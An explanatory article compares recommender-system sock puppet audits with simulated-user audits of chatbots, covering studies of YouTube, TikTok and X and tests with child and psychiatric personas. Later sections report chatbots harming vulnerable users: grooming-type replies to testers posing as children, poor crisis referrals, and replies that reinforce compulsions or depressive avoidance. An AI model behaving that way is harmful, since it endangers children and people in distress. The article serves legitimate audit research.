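# Lessons from recommender system audits for independent audits of chatbots

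## What is an audit with simulated users, and how does a chatbot differ from a feed?

A recommender system is software that chooses and ranks the items a person sees, such as the videos in a TikTok feed or the suggestions beside a YouTube video. The companies that run these systems disclose little about how they work, so since the 2010s outside researchers have tested them by setting up fake accounts, having the accounts watch and click in planned ways, and recording what the platform shows them. Researchers now test chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini in a similar way, with a language model, a script or a human tester playing the user. Some of these chatbot tests focus on people a bad answer could hurt more than most, such as children and people in mental distress.

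Both kinds of test are algorithm audits. *Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as repeatedly querying an algorithm and observing its output to draw conclusions about its hidden workings and possible effects. The paper distinguishes audits from A/B tests and software test suites. In an A/B test, a company shows different versions of a product to different users and studies how the users behave, whereas an audit studies the system. A software test suite gives a pass or a fail for each case, but an auditor has to look at many cases together to reach a finding. An audit also doesn't need the company's permission, and the company may not know about it.

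The method is older than internet platforms. Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a common version for the job market, researchers send employers equivalent résumés with randomly assigned names, such as "Emily" or "Lakisha". If the résumés from "Emily" get more replies, the name is the likely reason. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed auditing internet platforms in a similar way. They noticed that these audits would have a different kind of target. A housing audit estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, so no single landlord mattered much. An audit of Google's search engine examines the product of one company, and that company has strong reasons to object.

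"Audit" can also mean checking records and controls against a standard, as in accounting. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), which examines audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, argues that this compliance approach suits fairly static systems but works poorly for software that responds to its users. It proposes simulating users and analysing how the system responds.

### Five ways to audit an algorithm

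Sandvig and colleagues distinguished five audit designs. The table gives their main strengths and limits, with some additions from *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems* (2021), the Ada Lovelace Institute's guide to auditing methods for regulators.

| Design | What the auditor does | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the algorithm | What the designers set the system to optimise | How the system behaves once it meets real data |
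| User survey | Asks users what they saw, or collects records from them | Roughly which problems people run into | What caused those problems |
| Scraping audit | Sends many queries and saves the results | What a platform returns for a given query | What a particular kind of user would see |
| Sock puppet audit | Runs programs that pose as users | How the output changes when one feature of the user changes | What real people experience, since a puppet is only a stand-in |
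| Crowdsourced audit | Recruits people to use the platform and report back | What the platform shows to actual people | Which of the many differences between those people affected the output |

The categories have since blurred. The Ada Lovelace Institute counts a sixth design, in which the auditor collects data through an API, the interface that a company offers to programmers. Data donation, in which people hand over their own watch histories or chat logs, developed from the user survey and is more reliable because it doesn't depend on people's memory.

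Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising, and they expected US computer-misuse law to make sock puppets unworkable in many important cases. Researchers went on to use sock puppets anyway. The design is attractive because, of the five, it comes closest to the résumé experiment. The auditor decides what the account has watched and can change one thing at a time. The auditor can also give a puppet a trait that people may be unwilling to discuss with a researcher, such as poverty or HIV status.

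### A sock puppet audit, step by step

*How Audit Methodologies Can Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2023) reduces the procedure to making the puppets, recording what the platform recommends to them, and using the records to test hypotheses. The procedure is easier to follow if the first step is split into two, creating the account and giving it a history.

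Creating the account begins with a persona, a description of the person the account is meant to represent. In most audits, the persona is a short list of interests. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) instead draws personas from survey data and uses a language model to generate each one's behavior. Accounts can be expensive because platforms try to block automated sign-ups and often require a verified phone number, so many auditors skip the login and let a browser cookie identify the puppet. In *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, each puppet was an automated Firefox browser with Kyrgyz as its preferred language, running in an isolated container on a machine physically in the country. The researchers discarded each puppet after one run so that its viewing history could not affect later runs.

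A new account gives the platform little information about the user, so the auditor next builds a watch history for it. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, had each puppet watch 40 videos on one topic, for up to 30 minutes each. Chandio and colleagues used 32 videos, either fringe videos or popular mainstream ones on the same subjects. Lahsaini, Lechiakh and Maurer (2024), in *Auditing health-related recommendations in social media*, had four of their profiles watch between 70 and 130 videos, for three minutes each, on themes ranging from medical lectures to conspiracy theories. None of these numbers follows an agreed standard, and Chandio and colleagues wrote their paper partly because auditors were making such choices without guidelines.

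The puppet then records what the platform shows it. On YouTube, it might save the homepage, the search results, the video that plays next and the list at the side. To see where recommendations lead, the auditor opens a seed video, follows one of the suggestions, follows another from there, and so on. The possible paths form a branching tree that is too large to explore fully. Chandio and colleagues gathered at least 40 recommendations per video, so a tree *n* levels deep has at least 40ⁿ paths, or about 10¹⁶ for the ten levels they explored. A puppet also can't go back and try another branch, because what it has just watched will alter what it sees next, so every path needs a fresh puppet with the same training. The researchers followed five paths: one that always took the first suggestion, one that always took the last, and three in between.

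The records mean little without a comparison. A control account is identical to the test account except for the one factor under study. Liu and colleagues tested what happens when users try to get rid of a topic. After the training, some of their puppets pressed "Not interested", others disliked videos or deleted them from the history, and a control group only refreshed the homepage. If the topic faded for the control group too, those actions could not explain all of the decline.

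Controls matter this much because a feed changes for reasons unrelated to the experiment. People upload new videos every minute, servers in different regions may hold different indexes, and the company may be testing a new feature on some accounts. Any of these can be a confound, something that varies along with the factor under test and could explain the result instead. Chandio and colleagues dealt with this by running puppets in synchronised pairs that reached the same point in their trees within a few seconds of each other. They also ran everything from one location and used at least eight identical crawls for each setting.

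### What changes when the system is a chatbot

A feed selects from existing content. YouTube has not published the details of its recommender, but Lahsaini and colleagues describe a likely process in which the system picks candidate videos according to the user's history and context, then ranks them. An auditor can label each video once as harmful or harmless, then count how often it appears. A chatbot's language model writes each reply anew by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, and the same question can get a different answer the next time. The auditor therefore needs every reply read and scored, and when there are thousands, another language model, called an LLM judge, usually does this. The auditor also has to repeat the same conversation several times to learn whether an answer was typical.

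In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) use three language models in each conversation: the chatbot under test, one that plays a user with a psychiatric vulnerability, and one that scores the chatbot's replies. They ran every combination of user and chatbot three times.

Because a feed selects content and a chatbot writes it, auditors can also hold the companies responsible for different things. A feed audit finds that the platform chose to show a harmful video, made by someone else, to a certain kind of viewer. With a chatbot, the company's own product wrote the harmful text.

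The tester's inputs differ at least as much. A feed bot sends clicks, likes and seconds of watch time, which a programmer can fix in advance. A chatbot tester has to write sentences, and a sentence conveys a good deal besides its question. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke, 2025) describes an example. Earlier researchers had tested language models for bias against African American English with pairs of tweets, one in that dialect and one that paid workers had "translated" into standard English. The workers also had instructions to correct punctuation, spell out acronyms and remove emoticons. The two versions therefore differed in formality as well as dialect, and a model that responded worse to one of them might have been reacting to either difference. The same problem arises when a tester writes messages for a simulated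 fourteen-year-old. If the teenager's messages are shorter and vaguer than the adult's, the two users differ in more than age.

A simulated user must also respond to what the chatbot just wrote, whereas a feed bot can work through its list of videos whatever the platform recommends. Two conversations with the same persona can therefore diverge after the first reply, so chatbot audits have no exact equivalent of Chandio and colleagues' synchronised pairs. Auditors must also decide how hard the simulated user pushes. Weilnhammer and colleagues instructed theirs to stay in character while trying to draw out an unsafe response. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it measures how a chatbot responds to a determined tester, and ordinary users with the same condition may never push as hard.

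A smaller complication is that a tester can reach a chatbot through either the consumer interface (the website or app that the public uses) or the API. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of chatbots' shopping advice, treats the two as separate things to audit.

Chatbots also differ from feeds in how they cause harm. Sandvig and colleagues give an example of the usual case for feeds. In 2012, some YouTube uploaders put revealing thumbnails on their videos and marked them as responses to popular topical videos, which made YouTube more likely to recommend them to people following the news. One such recommendation proves nothing, because it could have appeared for many reasons. The problem is a widespread pattern, so feed audits mostly report shares and averages. With a chatbot, a single reply can be enough to cause harm, for instance by helping a suicidal person make a plan, and an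 average over a thousand conversations could hide that reply.

Other harm from chatbots builds up slowly. Weilnhammer and colleagues use the term "vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop" for a conversation in which each reply looks kind or harmless by itself, but the sequence strengthens the thinking that keeps the person ill. A test with one question and one scored answer cannot detect this. Their test conversations run for up to ten turns, and the judge scores each turn as well as the whole conversation. Ten turns is still short compared with the months some people spend talking to the same chatbot. The contrast with feeds is one of degree, because a single video can also do serious harm to some viewers. But an auditor of chatbots has to plan for both single bad replies and slow build-up, and score each differently.

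### Who counts as independent

A third-party audit is a systematic test of a deployed system by people who neither built it nor answer to its maker. The DRCF, a forum of UK digital regulators, uses "algorithmic auditing" more broadly to include audits by firms that the company appoints, by regulators, and by researchers acting on their own initiative. These researchers are the most independent of the three. *Independent evaluations*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, gives the usual reason for wanting outside auditors, which is that organisations may go easier on themselves than others would.

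Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many organisations that assess AI are small and can come to depend on the companies whose products they test. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to disclose financial relationships, observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and auditing, and choose their own measures instead of checking the company's. They also reserve the word "audit" for work with deep access to non-public information, which would exclude nearly every sock puppet study. They reason that outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but see too little to judge the risk. That is a fair warning about what outside tests can establish, but it sets aside the older usage, in which auditors worked from the outside by design.

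Independence comes in degrees. The Weilnhammer study has two corresponding authors, one of whom lists Microsoft AI among his affiliations. The study tested nine chatbots from five other companies. That author did not build the chatbots or answer to their makers, so the study meets the definition, but a reader might still want to know that he had ties to a competitor.

### Who counts as vulnerable

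A vulnerable user is someone more likely than most to be harmed by a given response, for example because of age or mental illness. Vulnerability therefore depends on the situation as well as the person. A child who asks a chatbot for help with fractions is in little danger from the answer, but an adult with no diagnosed mental illness may be in considerable danger if they are recently bereaved and awake in the middle of the night.

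Weilnhammer and colleagues separate who the user is from what the user wants. They define five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) and six intents, including seeking reassurance, seeking permission for something risky and relying emotionally on the chatbot. Combining each vulnerability with each intent gives 30 simulated users. The combinations matter because the effect of a reply can depend on who receives it. Most people who ask whether they locked the door can hear "I'm sure you did" without any ill effect, but the same answer can reinforce the compulsion of someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who may ask again in ten minutes. As a control, the researchers also simulate a psychologically healthy adult with the same six intents, to test whether the vulnerability changes the chatbot's reply or the request alone would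 have produced it.

### Four debates

Auditors of feeds have argued for years over four problems that also arise with chatbots. The first is realism. *How researchers are upping their game to audit recommender systems* (AlgorithmWatch, 2022) warns that a bot's experience of a platform may be so unlike a person's that it is meaningless. The second is personalization, meaning any change in output caused by what the system knows or infers about the user. It is disputed because two accounts can receive different results by chance alone. The third is deception. Researchers often hide that their accounts are fake to keep the results realistic, as *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes, and someone has to judge whether the findings justify it. The fourth is repeatability. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) criticizes the practice of running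 an audit once, with no established method, on a system that keeps changing.

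## How much must bot users on social feeds resemble real people?

In the summer of 2021, the *Wall Street Journal* published an experiment with more than a hundred automated accounts on TikTok, according to the project's entry in the Online Journalism Awards, *Inside TikTok's Dangerously Addictive Algorithm*. The Journal gave each bot an age, a location and a set of interests, but never entered the interests into the app. 9to5Mac reported that each bot checked the hashtags and images of the videos in its feed, stopped to watch the ones that matched its interests, and rewatched some of them. One bot, kentucky_96, was assigned an interest in sadness and depression. It paused on its first sad video less than three minutes after it started. After it had seen 224 videos, in about 36 minutes of watching, 93% of the videos TikTok showed it from then on were about sadness or depression.

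TikTok replied that the bots did not behave like real users, which is a reasonable objection. A depressed teenager probably also watches football clips, gets bored and opens links from friends, whereas the Journal's bot kentucky_96 kept lingering on one theme. The Journal had also run bots with diverse interests, and their feeds narrowed quickly too. That answers part of the objection, though a bot with five interests still follows them more steadily than a person would. The academic audit *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok* (Boeker and Urman, 2022) called the Journal's results interesting but the test limited in scope and "not strictly scientific".

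TikTok has made the same reply to other audits. When the Journal later used teen accounts to see what TikTok showed about the war between Israel and Hamas, a spokesperson said the experiment "in no way reflects the behaviors or experiences of real teens", Townhall reported. The company responded similarly to an academic audit of its political videos during the 2024 US election, according to Particle News' *peer reviewed audit finds tiktok pushed more republican content in 2024 us race*. A platform can say this about any bot study, because no bot is a real user. The objection is useful only if researchers can tell which findings would change with a more realistic bot, and they have now tested several ways of finding out.

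### Bots that accept every recommendation

The largest of the scripted audits is *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023). It tested whether YouTube gives partisan viewers more of their own side's politics and then leads them toward extreme material. The researchers trained 100,000 sock puppets, each of which watched 30 seconds of 100 random videos from one of five political categories, ranging from very left to very right. The puppets were not signed in to Google accounts.

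The researchers estimated each video's political slant from the Twitter users who had tweeted it. They counted how many well-known right-wing accounts (R) and left-wing accounts (L) those users followed, and calculated the slant as (R − L)/(R + L), which runs from −1 (very left) to +1 (very right). After training, each puppet recorded its YouTube homepage, then opened a seed video and followed the "up next" suggestions to a depth of 20 videos.

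The homepages were clearly partisan. The first recommendation had a 58.0% chance of being very left for a very-left puppet and a 65.5% chance of being very right for a very-right one. The trails gave much less evidence that YouTube pulls people toward extremes. Among the very-right videos that very-right puppets watched, the average slant moved only from +0.77 to +0.79. But the share of very-right videos these puppets got was about 37% higher at the end of the trail than at the start. Recommendations from channels that earlier researchers had classed as problematic, such as QAnon and conspiracy channels, rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of the puppets encountered at least one.

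Haroon and colleagues acknowledge that they had no data on what real users click. Their puppets followed every up-next suggestion, so the audit describes what would happen to a viewer who did the same. The 36.1% figure depends heavily on this because it counts every puppet that received even one problematic recommendation anywhere on its trail, and a person who stops watching after three videos has fewer chances to see one.

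How a bot chooses what to click can even reverse an audit's finding. *How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Dar and Nithyanand, 2024), the published version of their study of audit settings, describes a simulation by Ribeiro and colleagues in which users who blindly took the next suggestion saw more and more niche content. When users instead chose according to what they valued, niche content became less prominent.

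Researchers can copy a bot's viewing habits from real people instead of guessing at them. For *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2023), Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues started with a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing had been recorded by the market research company Nielsen. They picked 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each, 32 from centrist viewers and 93 from people who watched varying amounts of far-right content.

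For each history, four bots signed in and watched the same first 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. The control bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always took the top suggestion in the sidebar, one took a random video from the top 30 in the sidebar, and one took a random video from the top 15 on the homepage. The researchers then subtracted the partisanship of what each of the other three bots watched from the partisanship of what the control watched. If the recommender were pushing people toward extremes, the result would be negative.

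Under all three rules, the bots that relied on YouTube's recommendations watched less partisan videos, on average, than the person had. The gap was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in the viewing history. In the researchers' regression, the baseline gap was 0.016 when bots chose randomly from the sidebar, 0.029 when they took the top suggestion and 0.047 when they chose randomly from the homepage. The standard deviation between videos on this scale is about 0.08. The researchers conclude that YouTube's recommendations have, if anything, a moderating effect, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019.

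The two studies seem to disagree mostly because they compare the recommendations with different things. Haroon and colleagues compared very-right puppets with moderate ones and found that the very-right puppets got more right-wing videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues compared the recommendations with what the same person would have watched anyway. A feed can be far more partisan than the average viewer's and still be milder than what its owner would choose. The first study's results fit this explanation. Haroon and colleagues plotted the slant of the homepage's top recommendation against the slant of the training videos and found a slope of 0.58. A slope of 1 would have meant that YouTube matched the training exactly, so the recommendations were milder than the training videos.

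Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that an ordinary audit can't show that a recommender causes extreme viewing, because it doesn't make this comparison with the person's own choices. They also object that some audits give their bots more extreme content than any real user watches. In their panel, the far-right type made up only 1.12% of viewing histories.

Their design has limits too. The real person saw YouTube's recommendations while choosing the videos in the history, so the control represents that person's usual mixture of recommendations, searches, subscriptions and links from elsewhere, not viewing without a recommender. The bots also fitted several months of viewing into two or three days, and they replayed histories from 2021 and 2022 on YouTube as it was in early 2023. The researchers doubt that the speed mattered but can't rule it out.

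### Which settings change the result

Auditors of YouTube have reached opposite conclusions even when they used similar methods. Chandio and colleagues cite two audits of its political leaning, one by Haroon and colleagues that found it leaned right and one by Ibrahim and colleagues that found it leaned left. The two teams maintained their accounts differently, watched different fractions of each video and started from different seeds. Any of these differences might have caused the disagreement, so Chandio and colleagues changed such settings one at a time and compared the recommendations by popularity, variety of channels and topic. The table gives their main results, with popularity as the example.

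| Setting | What Chandio and colleagues compared | Did the recommendations differ significantly? |
|---|---|---|
| Seed video | Popular or fringe seed, after fringe training | Yes: 4.9 million average views against 1.7 million |
| Training videos | Popular or fringe training, before a fringe seed | Yes: 4.3 million against 1.8 million |
| Watch history | Cleared or kept after training | Yes: 12.3 million against 8.5 million |
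| Depth of the trail | First or tenth step | Yes: 13.7 million against 6.0 million |
| Login | Google account or browser cookie only | No |
| Watch length | 100%, 50%, 25% or 10% of each video | No |
| Opening a video | Mouse click or loading the address directly | No |

The seed video generally mattered more than the training. A single recent video could outweigh much of the 32-video history before it, which the researchers call a recency bias. Two teams could therefore train identical puppets and still disagree about YouTube if one then opened a news clip and the other a sermon.

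Neither login nor watch length, the choices auditors might worry about most, made a significant difference. Chandio and colleagues list watch length among the differences that could explain why the two political audits conflict, but their own results don't support that explanation. The seed is a more likely explanation, as is any difference in whether the accounts kept their histories.

But the negative results are weaker than the positive ones. The researchers had only four recommendation trees per setting in these tests. When they compared watching half of each video with watching a quarter, the 95% confidence interval for the effect on average views ran from −3.5 million to +1.5 million, so they could have missed a sizeable difference. They also didn't measure political slant, which the two audits had disagreed about.

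Studies directly disagree on whether logging in matters. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found in their own tests that signed-out browsing differed from signed-in browsing in how closely the recommendations resembled the videos already watched. They give no figures for this difference, and their bots had much longer viewing histories than the 32 videos in the other study. Auditors still have some reason to use real accounts if they can, and should otherwise at least check the difference on a small sample.

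None of this transfers automatically to another platform. According to the Journal's experiment, the time a user lingers on a video was the strongest signal on TikTok, so a bot that watched 10% of each video there would presumably get a very different feed. Chandio and colleagues limit their advice to YouTube, except for recommending that auditors publish their settings.

On Twitter, the settings in doubt were how many accounts a bot follows and how far it scrolls. *Auditing the audits* (2024) tests both on a simulated version of the platform. The researchers asked volunteers to install a browser add-on that recorded their timelines. From 739 active users, they collected more than 16.7 million views of tweets, with 91,129 likes and 20,724 retweets, and trained a model to predict which tweets a person would like or retweet. They then built two versions of the timelines of 6,363 French accounts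 over 15 days, one with the highest predicted engagement first and one with the newest tweets first. Because they had built both versions, they could see how well an auditor with unrealistic bots would measure the difference between them.

Bots that followed too few accounts made the newest-first and engagement feeds look more alike than they were. With 10 to 100 followed accounts, the median tweet was 2.8 hours old in the newest-first feed and 4.8 hours old in the engagement feed. With a realistic number of followed accounts, the medians were 47 minutes and 4.5 hours. Following more accounts gave the engagement feed many more tweets to draw from, so its selection departed further from recency. The paper states in one sentence that small numbers of followed accounts exaggerate the difference, but its figures and discussion contradict this.

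Short sessions had the reverse effect. With realistic session lengths, the engagement feed scored about 30% lower than the newest-first feed on the researchers' measure of author diversity. An auditor who collected only the top ten tweets would have measured a gap of 40%.

Earlier auditors had chosen these numbers more or less arbitrarily. Bartley and colleagues, for example, had each bot follow between 55 and 59 accounts, although three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150. If a bot follows few accounts and also scrolls briefly, the two errors bias the results in opposite directions, and the auditor can't tell from the results which one is larger.

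The simulation also shows that an audit with realistic users can still mislead if it averages over them. Across all users, the engagement feed showed tweets by far-right members of parliament 69.6% more often than the newest-first feed did, which looks like a bias toward the right. When the researchers separated the users by political leaning, the feed mostly favored politicians close to each user's own views. Far-left users, for example, saw 42.2% more tweets from communist members. The exact percentages apply only to the simulation, which left out tweets from accounts the user doesn't follow and, unlike Twitter, didn't adapt the feed to each user's past behavior.

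### Control instead of likeness

Some researchers answer the realism objection by arguing that an experiment doesn't need lifelike subjects if every group has the same ones. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* makes the most developed case for this. Its argument doesn't depend on realism, even though its accounts are in one respect more lifelike than scripted puppets. A language model, GPT-4o, reads each post and decides what the persona would do.

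The researchers ran 1,120 accounts on X from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election. Each of the 14 personas had 80 accounts and combined census demographics with a Pew Research Center political type, such as "Faith and Flag Conservatives" or "Progressive Left". Each account had eight sessions a day of about ten minutes, half on the algorithmic For You feed and half on the Following feed, which shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order. The model could like each post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

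The For You feed showed 39.2% more toxic posts, 32.3% more polarizing posts and 23.3% more right-leaning posts than the Following feed, but no significant increase in left-leaning posts. The absolute rise in toxic posts was small, from 3.9% of the Following feed to about 5.4% of the For You feed. The For You feed showed left-leaning personas 80.3% more toxic posts, while the change for right-leaning personas was not significant.

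The researchers also gave some accounts within each persona a different apparent age, gender or location, without changing the model's instructions. Averaged over all personas, these changes had little effect on what X showed. There were statistically detectable effects for individual personas, but they went in different directions and largely cancelled out.

The researchers admit that GPT-4o may react to posts differently from a person, and that they don't know whether it is the best model to use. They argue that the method only needs it to behave the same way on every copy of a persona, and to be "realistic enough to trigger personalization". Suppose GPT-4o likes angry posts more often than a person would. It does so on both the account that appears to be 25 and the one that appears to be 55, so the excess disappears when the auditor subtracts one account's results from the other's.

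The argument is sound if the model's oddity changes the results for both accounts by the same amount. But X might respond differently to a 25-year-old who likes angry posts than to a 55-year-old who does. The auditor would then have measured a real difference, but only among users who like angry posts, and wouldn't know how many such users exist.

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison between the two feeds is more exposed to the problem, because the model's likes and follows help shape the feed and so affect how much toxic content it contains. The instructions told each agent to take some action at least once every five posts, but many people only read. The time an agent spent on a post also depended on how long GPT-4o took to process it. If X treats lingering as a sign of interest, as TikTok seems to, it was partly responding to GPT-4o's speed. All the accounts were also new, and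 the researchers note that X may treat established users differently. The 39.2% figure is therefore evidence that X's algorithm promotes toxic posts to accounts that behave this way, but it would be risky to quote it as the increase that Americans experienced.

### What real users' records add

Data donation avoids the question of resemblance because the records show real users' behavior. EU data protection law makes donation easier by letting people download the data a platform holds about them. Tubefilter's *Between 30% and 50% of videos TikTok shows users are based on...* (2024) reports on a study by Karan Vombatkere, Franziska Roesner and others that used such files from TikTok. In the study, 30% to 50% of the first 1,000 videos TikTok recommended to a new account were based on interests it had learned. By comparison, the feed of the bot kentucky_96 was 93% sad or depressive after 224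 videos. The two percentages measure different things, since only the bot's is limited to a single theme, but the contrast suggests that few ordinary users have feeds as saturated as the bot's.

Auditors can also use donated records to build better bots. The volunteers in *Auditing the audits* had a median session of 30 tweets on desktop computers, and the researchers published the full distribution so that later auditors could copy it. Hosseinmardi and colleagues replayed viewing histories from a paid research panel for the same purpose.

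Such records can't show what would have happened otherwise. If a donor's feed fills up with sad videos, the cause might be that the donor lingered on them, searched for them or followed people who post them, or that TikTok responded to the donor's age. All of these happened to the same person at the same time, and nobody can rerun that person's month with one of them removed. Some records also leave out what the platform offered. Nielsen's panel recorded the videos people opened but not the ones YouTube recommended, so a researcher can't tell whether a viewer was refusing extreme recommendations. The browser add-on on Twitter was better because it saved every tweet on the screen.

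Donated data may also lack the people an auditor most wants to study. Donation is intrusive, and volunteers may differ from everyone else. Rare kinds of user would be hard to find even if volunteers were typical. From a panel of almost 88,000 people, Hosseinmardi and colleagues found only 90 who were heavy viewers of far-right videos and had watched enough to be included. They could study this group only by running bots repeatedly on the few histories they had. At the same rate, a group the size of the 739 Twitter volunteers would contain about one such person.

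A platform could settle more of these questions by experimenting on its own users, since it can change one thing for a randomly chosen group of real people. Outsiders rarely see such experiments, and the experiments raise problems of their own. Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment* (2026) reports that in August 2026 senators were asking TikTok about one in which some users went without a safeguard.

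### Which claims need a realistic user

To support a claim about what people typically see, an audit needs realistic users in realistic proportions. The 36.1% from Haroon and colleagues, for example, can't support the claim that a third of YouTube viewers encounter problematic channels. For that, the auditor would have to know how many videos people watch in a row, how often they follow recommendations, and how many already have a very-right viewing history. Those numbers can only come from records of real users, which the auditor can analyze directly or use to program bots.

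Bots need to resemble real people much less when the claim is that the system responds to a particular signal. The test account has to send the signal, the auditor needs a matching control account, and the platform has to treat both as users worth personalizing for. In a second experiment by Hosseinmardi and colleagues, bots watched 30 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched abruptly to a centrist's. Few people change their politics that suddenly, but the switch made the response easier to measure than a more natural change of taste would have. YouTube's sidebar stopped recommending far-right videos after 30 to 40 more videos, while the homepage was still recommending a few after 90. This shows that the two parts of the site react to recent viewing at different speeds.

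It is harder to generalize about how strongly a feed responds to a signal than about whether it responds, because the strength can depend on the kind of user. On X, the For You feed greatly increased toxic posts for one political side but not the other. On YouTube, the moderating effect was strongest for the heaviest viewers of far-right content. If an auditor had used only one kind of bot in either study, the measured effect would have been real for that kind of user but might have been wrong for everyone else. An auditor can solve this problem by running several kinds of bot and reporting their results separately, but not by making a single bot more lifelike.

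Bots hardly need to resemble the typical user when an audit claims only that a serious harm can happen. In a later TikTok test, the Journal registered 12 bots as 13-year-olds and had them spend time on videos about weight loss, alcohol and gambling. *Tiktok wsj algorithm change eating disorder* (techyes, 2021) quotes one response, which conceded that most people have a different experience on TikTok but added that "even one person having that experience is one too many". By that standard, the auditor has to show only that some real child could plausibly behave as the bot did. It is easy to imagine a 13-year-old who lingers on every weight-loss video, but estimating how many there are would require looking at the feeds of actual 13-year-olds.

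## How well can auditors imitate a child or a person in distress talking to a chatbot?

A bot can pass as a 13-year-old on TikTok by giving a birth date and lingering on certain videos. A tester posing as a 13-year-old in a chat also has to write the child's half of the conversation. Some auditors have adults improvise as children. Others adapt patient cases written for medical teaching, or give a language model a persona and have it write the messages.

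### Adults posing as children

ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* describes a 2025 test of Character.AI, a platform where anyone can publish a chatbot with a personality, often modeled on a celebrity or fictional character. Adults working for the advocacy group ran accounts for five invented children aged 12 to 15. Emma, for example, was a lonely 13-year-old *Star Wars* fan with autism and depression. The testers based the personas on documented conversations between Character.AI and real children, profiles of real children, and advice from parents and online safety experts.

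For each child they played, the testers chose ten popular chatbots that would appeal to that child and talked to each one for 15 minutes. They stated the child's age within the first five minutes, so Character.AI had it from both the conversation and the account. They then dropped the chatbots that gave only perfunctory replies and held conversations of 30 to 60 minutes with the remaining 26. In about 50 hours, they logged 669 harmful replies, including 296 that they classed as grooming or sexual exploitation.

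The group summarizes this as one harmful interaction every five minutes, but the rate depends on how the testers spent their time. The first round would have taken about 12.5 of the 50 hours, so they spent roughly three-quarters of the test with the more talkative chatbots. They also raised sensitive topics themselves in some conversations. A real child would probably lose interest in a dull chatbot too, and some children do bring up sensitive topics, but the test doesn't measure how often children do either.

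It is also unclear how closely the testers' messages resembled children's. An adult who has read children's conversations can imitate their interests and worries, but their spelling, vocabulary and patience are harder to copy. The group's method section doesn't describe any comparison with messages written by children. All of the testers said they felt some compulsion to talk for longer than they had intended, so the length of the conversations partly reflects how adults respond to these chatbots.

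Asking teenagers what they would write to a chatbot doesn't fully show auditors how to imitate them. *Participatory Development and Pilot Testing of an Adolescent Health Promotion Chatbot* describes a 2021 project with an older kind of chatbot. In focus groups, the teenagers suggested few questions for it and made little small talk. When they tried it on their own phones with no researcher present, many of them opened with small talk. Auditors' scripts tend to start with the user's problem instead. *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, a 2025 test about eating and body weight, uses questions that researchers thought adolescents might ask and describes its personas as "relatively simplistic".

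### Clinical training cases

Medical teachers already train students with realistic written cases about patients. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) adapted three such cases about teenagers, involving suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and substance use. Using standardized prompts, one investigator played each teenager with each of 25 popular chatbots, for a total of 75 conversations. Two pediatricians then rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot had produced them.

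General assistants such as ChatGPT received the top rating for appropriateness in 25 of 30 conversations. Companion chatbots, which play a character or a friend, received it in 10 of 45. General assistants also referred the teenager to a specific source of help more often, in 22 of 30 conversations compared with 5 of 45 for the companions. Because the prompts were standardized, the tester's writing style is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

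The absolute figures depend more on the cases. A teaching case has to contain the clues that a student is supposed to notice. A real teenager might mention only that school is going badly, and a chatbot that responds well to the teaching case could miss the problem. The study also ran each case only once on each chatbot, so it can't show how much a chatbot's answers vary. In Science News' *As teens in crisis turn to AI chatbots, simulated chats highlight risks*, Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, who was not involved in the study, asks whether the average teenager is at risk or whether these are "extreme exceptions". The study can't answer his question because it used only three cases.

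A looser script makes conversations more natural but harder to compare. In *Evaluating Generative AI Psychotherapy Chatbots Used by Youth*, evaluators received a persona and talked freely with therapy chatbots over several turns. They could respond to what the chatbot had just written, as a young person would. But one chatbot might score worse than another because the evaluator led it into a more difficult conversation.

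### A language model as the patient

Human testers are slow, and a large audit needs hundreds of conversations. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play the users in their SIM-VAIL framework. It played 30 user profiles, each combining one of five vulnerabilities with one of six intents, in 810 conversations with nine chatbots.

Three clinical psychiatrists developed the profiles. In one, a depressed user has been canceling plans and skipping therapy, and wants to hear that this is justified or even wise. Under general instructions, the model had to write naturally as that person and steer toward the intent without ever stating it. It could express suicidal or paranoid thoughts, but could not ask for methods of self-harm or violence. The researchers added this rule so that an obviously forbidden request could not explain a harmful reply.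 Conversations ended after ten turns, or earlier if the model playing the user judged that the chatbot had failed. The median was eight turns.

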